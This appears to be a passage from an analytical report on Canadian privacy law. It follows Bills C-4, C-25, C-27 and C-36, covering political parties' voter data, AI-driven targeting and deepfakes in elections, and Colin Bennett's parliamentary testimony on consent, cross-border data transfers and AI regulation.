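The full Senate voted down a motion to delete Part 4 and another to add minimum safeguards. It then adopted an amendment under which the provisions giving Ottawa exclusive control would lapse after three years, to give the government time to write something better. The House of Commons rejected this on March 12, citing a tradition that senators defer to it on election law, especially when all the recognised parties agree. The tradition makes sense for most election rules, but it is a weaker reason here because the parties' agreement was what critics objected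 to. The Senate gave way, and Bill C-4 became law that day with Part 4 intact.

The committee returned to the subject in May. In the Senate of Canada's *Privacy Issues Regarding Federal Political Parties under the Canada Elections Act* (2026), the majority called the rules "gravely inadequate" and Canada an outlier among democracies. The majority quoted Bennett's brief several times, including on self-regulation, breaches and oversight.

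By then another bill, C-25, was well advanced. The Government of Canada (2026) had announced it on March 26, two weeks after Bill C-4 passed. The House approved C-25 on June 11, and the Senate of Canada heard that every party in the House had supported it. It became law on June 18 as the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026).

Bill C-25 restored much of what Bill C-65 had contained and went further on enforcement. A party's policy must now require security measures suited to the data's sensitivity. It must also forbid selling personal information, misleading people about why the party collects it, or publishing it to cause harm. The maximum penalty for a party that breaks its policy rose from $5,000 to $100,000. Simard had told the senators that she couldn't compel evidence in such cases without going to a judge. The new law lets her office summon witnesses and demand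 documents. A registered party that doesn't file a policy in time can lose its registration.

These changes meet some of Bennett's objections, but not the main ones.

| What Bennett asked for | The Canada Elections Act after Bill C-25 |
|---|---|
| Consent before a party collects personal data | Not required |
| Limits on what a party may collect | None, though the party must state the types of data it handles |
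| A right to see and correct one's file | None, and Bill C-4 stops provincial law from creating one |
| Notice of serious data breaches | The party must tell the people affected but needn't tell a regulator |
| Oversight shared with the privacy commissioner | The Commissioner of Canada Elections enforces each party's own policy |
| The same rules for parties and their contractors | Contractors must match the protection in the party's policy, but only they need consent |

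FIPA (2026), a British Columbia group that campaigns for privacy and access to information, argued in its submission on the bill that requiring a policy is not the same as giving rights to the people whose data it covers. The new safeguards set the same minimum security standard for every party, so the regime is somewhat more uniform than the one Bennett criticised in February. However, voters still can't find out what information a party holds about them unless the party chooses to tell them.

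Bennett had suggested bringing parties under the promised replacement for PIPEDA or, failing that, under a separate privacy statute. The government introduced the replacement, Bill C-36, three days before Bill C-25 became law.

### AI in election campaigns

Bennett's concern about AI follows from his concern about the databases. In his May 2026 talk, he said that AI makes it quicker to combine polling with social media data and to predict which issues matter, which districts might change hands and which voters a party might persuade. It also makes advertisements cheaper to produce, so a party can afford separate versions for ever smaller groups in its database. He also expected more synthetic images, video and text, and faster, more negative exchanges between campaigns. He thought all this would make it harder for voters to know what to believe and to hold anyone responsible.

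The best-documented of these uses is predictive modelling. Bennett quoted the campaign strategist Dan Robertson, who told a newspaper in 2022 that if a voter clicked three times on one of a party's Facebook advertisements, the party could send a volunteer to the voter's door with a fairly accurate profile and talking points written for that one person. His account is good evidence that campaigns had the method, though a strategist has reasons to make it sound effective. It also shows that campaigns could target voters closely without the AI systems that now write text and make video.

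Synthetic media is also well documented, but most of the known cases do not involve Canadian parties. Nichols (2026), in *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*, described fake videos of Prime Minister Mark Carney on Facebook, some promoting investment schemes and one appearing to show Carney calling for a ban on cars. Abroad, a fake recording of a party leader circulated during Slovakia's 2023 election, and in 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Senior Canadian officials have warned that deepfakes will probably affect the next federal election.

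The effect of cheaper advertising on targeting is also still mostly an expectation. It is plausible, since the cost of writing many versions used to limit how finely a party could divide its audience, but Bennett cited no Canadian campaign in which anyone had measured the change. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia went much further before the Senate committee, predicting that AI agents would soon use a thousand pieces of data to influence a single person's vote. Bennett's work with Lyon gives some reason for caution, because they had questioned whether better data wins elections at all. Finer targeting could still do harm without winning votes, and Bennett's brief lists possible effects such as more messages on divisive issues, attempts to discourage some people from voting, and governments that lack a clear mandate because they promised different things to different people.

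Bill C-25 dealt with only one of these problems. The bill made it an offence to create or distribute, with intent to mislead, an image or voice recording that people are likely to mistake for a candidate, party leader or election official. Obvious parody and satire are exempt. The offence applies however the fake is made, so it should not go out of date as the technology improves. Predictive modelling and micro-targeting remain lawful, and a party can use AI to guess voters' opinions without asking for their consent or showing them the result.

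## Evidence on Bill C-27 and its link to AI regulation

The exemption for political parties was also the last of five objections to Bill C-27 that Bennett raised with the House of Commons industry committee on October 26, 2023. All five concerned the CPPA, the bill's privacy part.

### What the bill contained

The government introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. The law firm Gowling WLG calls it an "omnibus" bill because it combined three proposed laws. The CPPA would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. A second law would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the privacy commissioner's decisions and impose fines the commissioner recommended. AIDA would have been Canada's first law on AI.

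AIDA focused on "high-impact" AI systems. A company responsible for one would have had to assess the risks, take steps to reduce them, keep records and publish a description of the system. The maker of software that ranks job applicants, for example, might have had to check whether the software marked down women or older people, correct any problem and explain publicly what the software did.

The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. By the time of the hearing, the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, had told MPs which kinds of system he meant to include but had not given them the wording of his AI amendments. His list included the algorithms behind search engines and social media. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found this puzzling and knew of no other country that treated those algorithms like AI used in policing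 or health care.

Other witnesses thought the category was too narrow. Brenda McPhail, then running a public policy programme at McMaster University, preferred the Toronto Police Service's approach. That approach sorts AI systems by level of risk, requires an assessment before even a low-risk label can be given, and prohibits some systems.

### Bennett's five points

In testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence*, 2023), Bennett compared the CPPA with Law 25, Quebec's recent overhaul of its privacy legislation. He warned that the CPPA's weaknesses could count against Canada when the European Commission reviewed its adequacy finding.

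Bennett started with the CPPA's consent rules. Section 15(5) required express consent unless implied consent was appropriate. Section 18(3) also let a company collect or use personal data without a person's knowledge or consent if it had a "legitimate interest" that outweighed any adverse effect on that person. The legitimate-interest test came from the GDPR, but the GDPR requires consent to be a specific, informed choice. Bennett thought the CPPA let a company either treat a customer's silence about unread terms of service as consent or decide for itself that its own interest was strong enough to proceed without consent. He wanted implied consent removed from the bill.

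Teresa Scassa, who also teaches law at Ottawa, agreed. She pointed out that the legitimate-interest exception came with safeguards. A reasonable person had to expect the use, the company could not use the data to influence the individual's behaviour, and it had to document its reasoning. A company could avoid these safeguards by claiming implied consent instead. The bill called implied consent "not appropriate" for activities under the exception, but Geist noted that a company would face no penalty for ignoring this. Adding a penalty might have closed much of the gap, though removing implied consent would have been simpler.

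Bennett also objected that the CPPA had no section on sending data abroad. For example, a furniture shop could send customers' names, addresses and purchase records to a call centre it had hired in a country where police can seize them without a warrant.

Under section 11(1) of the CPPA, the shop would have had to ensure, "by contract or otherwise", that the call centre protected the data to the same standard the shop had to meet. Section 19 would have let the shop send the records without its customers' knowledge or consent. The same rules would have applied to a call centre in Manitoba. A contract cannot bind the foreign police, and the CPPA did not expressly require the shop to look into their powers.

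Under section 17 of Quebec's private-sector law, as amended by Law 25, a shop in Quebec must also carry out an assessment before the records leave the province, even if they are only going to Ontario. It has to consider the law at the destination as well as the call centre's own practices. It can send the records only if it establishes that they will be adequately protected.

A shop in France could send its records to a call centre abroad without further safeguards if the call centre's country had an EU adequacy finding. Otherwise the shop would normally use standard contract terms and, since a European court ruling in 2020, would also have to check whether local law made those terms ineffective. But the shop might instead send the records to a contractor in Canada, which has an adequacy finding, and the contractor might pass them to the same call centre. Bennett expected the European Commission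 to ask what Canadian law required for that second transfer.

Bennett did not want Canada to draw up its own list of safe countries. Such lists take a long time and do little, in his view, to ensure that companies protect data in practice. Contracts between businesses tend to leave out the person the data is about. He thought Quebec's assessment was a sensible compromise and asked why the federal bill should not copy it, since many businesses had to comply with it anyway.

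The compromise lets the company judge the risk itself, a weakness Bennett had criticised in the legitimate-interest exception. A furniture shop is also poorly placed to judge another country's police powers. Bennett answered that the company must be ready to show its assessment to a regulator, so the rule depends on regulators asking often enough that companies take the assessment seriously.

Bennett also found it strange that the CPPA left out privacy impact assessments, which Canada had pioneered and other countries had adopted. This was slightly overstated, because the bill did require an assessment from a company relying on legitimate interest, as Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor at the University of Colorado, pointed out. Bennett wanted assessments in many more cases, particularly where a product used invasive technology, involved children or sensitive data, or was likely to put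 people's rights at high risk. He wanted companies to do them before developing the product, when changes are easier to make.

Another problem was that the CPPA never defined "sensitive", although several rules depended on how sensitive information was. It specified only that minors' information was sensitive, as Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) confirms. Bennett asked for a definition and a list of examples that courts and regulators could expand. A list would help with obvious cases such as medical records, but ordinary data can become sensitive when a company analyses it. Krishnamurthy gave the example of grocery purchases, which can reveal something about a shopper's health if they include plenty of potato chips and little fresh fruit.

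Bennett called the lack of proper privacy standards for federal parties "unjustifiable and untenable" and said that businesses resented it. He told MPs that the easy solution was to apply the CPPA to the parties. Geist and Scassa also wanted the parties covered. Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull replied that the government was studying the Chief Electoral Officer's recommendations and would say more later.

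Bennett supported parts of the bill. When a Liberal MP asked witnesses to name three things in it worth protecting, he named the privacy commissioner's new powers, including the penalties, which he said advocates had wanted for a long time.

### Harmonization and interoperability

Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Bennett about the distinction between harmonization and interoperability in his February 2021 submission on Bill C-11, the government's previous attempt to replace PIPEDA. Bennett explained that harmonization means making the text of different laws essentially the same. Interoperability allows the laws to differ as long as a regulator in one place accepts what a business has done to comply in another. A company that had completed a privacy impact assessment under Law 25 could use it elsewhere in Canada without starting again.

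His advice on Bill C-27 included both harmonization (copying Quebec's rule on transfers into federal law) and interoperability (accepting Quebec's assessments in other provinces). Krishnamurthy thought Canada could also benefit from some harmonization with Europe, especially on sensitive data, because it would protect Canadians and make transatlantic business easier.

Bennett worried that a weaker federal law would undermine Quebec's Law 25. Law 25 would still have covered most business inside the province, so the more likely harm was economic. Quebec companies would have had to meet stricter rules than their competitors elsewhere, and might have pressed the province to relax them. Bennett raised the question of economic impact but gave no estimate, and he told the committee that he was not an expert on Quebec law.

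### The indirect link to AI

Bennett did not discuss AIDA at the hearing, perhaps partly for lack of time. Witnesses had five minutes to address the whole bill, and Geist complained that they seemingly had to choose between privacy and AI. Geist wanted the committee to set the AI part aside or study it separately.

Other witnesses explained how the two parts were connected. Krishnamurthy described the CPPA as the law that would govern the data going into AI systems, while AIDA would regulate how people used them. McPhail compared the CPPA to a tap. A company needs a legal basis to train an AI model on personal data, and Krishnamurthy said that in the European Union this is usually legitimate interest. He added that a model can retain its training data and sometimes reproduce it. Rules that apply only once the model is in use may therefore come too late to protect the people whose data was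 used.

The case of Clearview AI supports their argument. Clearview copied photographs of people from public websites and used them to build a facial recognition system. Canadian privacy commissioners found that it had broken existing privacy laws, without needing an AI statute. Krishnamurthy acknowledged that enforcing that finding against a company based in the United States would be difficult.

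Bennett's proposals would probably have affected AI companies too. Without implied consent, a company would have had one fewer basis for training a model on its customers' data. Facial recognition would very likely have counted as an invasive technology that needed an assessment in advance. But these rules would have applied to all kinds of businesses, and Bennett presented them as privacy reforms.

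Another link is *Not Fit For Purpose*, the Centre for Digital Rights' report on the bill, dated October 2, 2023. The Centre said it had consulted mainly with Scassa, Bennett and Andrew Clement. Bennett told MPs that some of his recommendations came from the report and commended it to them.

The report made over 40 recommendations and called AIDA "foundationally flawed". It criticised AIDA for addressing harm to individuals but neglecting harm to groups and communities. If hiring software rejects slightly more applicants from one neighbourhood, for instance, no single applicant may be able to show much harm, even though the neighbourhood as a whole loses out. The report also criticised AIDA for covering too few algorithmic techniques, using contradictory language and providing weak enforcement powers. It called for the government to start again and not leave the work to the industry department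 alone.

These conclusions were the Centre's, and the summary does not say which of the three professors advised on AIDA or whether they agreed with every criticism, so it doesn't show what Bennett thought of AIDA. His views are clearer on a related proposal in the report, which would have restricted companies' use of automated decision systems in line with Article 22 of the GDPR. In his 2021 submission on the Privacy Act, Bennett had asked for a comparable protection against government decisions.

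### Arguments over consultation and consent

Turnbull defended the government's preparation of AIDA, telling the committee that it had gone through "over 300 consultations". McPhail had said that there was virtually no public consultation before the government put AIDA into the bill. Turnbull gave no dates, but both statements could be true if most of the consultations took place afterwards or in private. Even so, consultations on a finished draft would not have addressed McPhail's complaint that the public never had a chance to discuss which risks the law should cover.

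Champagne defended the bill as a whole in Parliament in November 2022, arguing that it would strengthen the commissioner, better protect minors' data and give businesses clear rules, IT World Canada reported. Geist and Krishnamurthy accepted that the bill was better than the existing law, though Krishnamurthy gave it a C+.

The committee's Liberal members also worried that strict consent rules would hold back useful products. Iqwinder Gaheer doubted that Google Street View would exist without something like the legitimate-interest exception. No company could ask every passer-by for permission before photographing a street.

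McPhail nevertheless wanted the exception removed entirely, and she acknowledged that her colleagues on the panel disagreed. She thought it was dangerous to let a company collect data secretly because it had decided its own interest mattered more, and she warned that companies might use the exception to justify and hide facial recognition. When Gaheer pressed her, she said if the exception stayed, companies should at least have to tell people about the collection and justify it publicly.

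Bennett had criticised the exception but asked only for the removal of implied consent. The Centre for Digital Rights wanted to keep a legitimate-interest rule and rewrite it so that a person's rights clearly ranked above a company's commercial interests. The Centre's proposal seems more workable than McPhail's because some uses, such as Street View, need a basis other than consent, and Parliament would find it hard to list them all in advance. But McPhail's objection to secrecy still stands, because people can't challenge a company's reasoning if they don't know it has their data.

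### From Bill C-27 to Bill C-36

Bill C-27 died in committee in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending the session. On June 15, 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36, the government's third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules.

Bill C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) reports that the bill followed a national AI strategy under which the government prefers targeted laws on particular AI risks. The bill's main AI provisions deal with automated decisions. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* that companies would have to be open about using such systems, and that a person could ask for an explanation of a prediction, recommendation or decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect. For example, someone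 refused a loan by a bank's software could ask the bank why. The bill does not include a right to contest such decisions, which the Centre for Digital Rights had also wanted.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) also affects AI, though less visibly, by defining personal information to include information "inferred about the individual", words that were not in the CPPA's definition. If a retailer's software infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant, that inference would count as personal information.

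Bill C-36 meets some of Bennett's five points.

| What Bennett asked for in 2023 | Bill C-36 as introduced |
|---|---|
| No implied consent | Still allowed where appropriate, but not for activities under the legitimate-interest exception |
| Rules on sending data abroad | A privacy impact assessment and steps to reduce the risks before data leaves Canada |
| Privacy impact assessments for risky products and services | Required before a company relies on legitimate interest or sends data abroad |
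| A definition of "sensitive" | Included, with examples such as health, biometric data and political opinions |
| Coverage of federal parties | The section on the law's scope covers commercial activities and does not name parties |

The rule on transfers is close to what he proposed, and Torys (2026), another law firm, considers it in line with Quebec's. It is narrower in that it applies only to data leaving Canada, not to data moving between provinces. The definition of "sensitive" information also closely follows his advice and includes political opinions, which political parties collect.

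Bennett's evidence was one of several reasons for the government to make these changes. The Centre for Digital Rights had asked for both, Krishnamurthy had also criticised the missing definition, and Quebec's transfer rule was already in force.

The new bill also includes the enforcement powers that Bennett praised, but would give them to a new five-member Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. The existing privacy commissioner would lose responsibility for businesses. OpenMedia's petition *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the cabinet would appoint the commission and that the commission would report to the minister whose job includes attracting AI investment. This may make the commission less willing to use its powers against companies the minister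 is trying to attract.

The Bloc Québécois has a similar concern. It supports the bill in principle but objects that the new commissioner would answer only to the government, according to *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude* (Morin, 2026). MPs were just beginning to study the bill on December 1, 2026, so PIPEDA remains in force.
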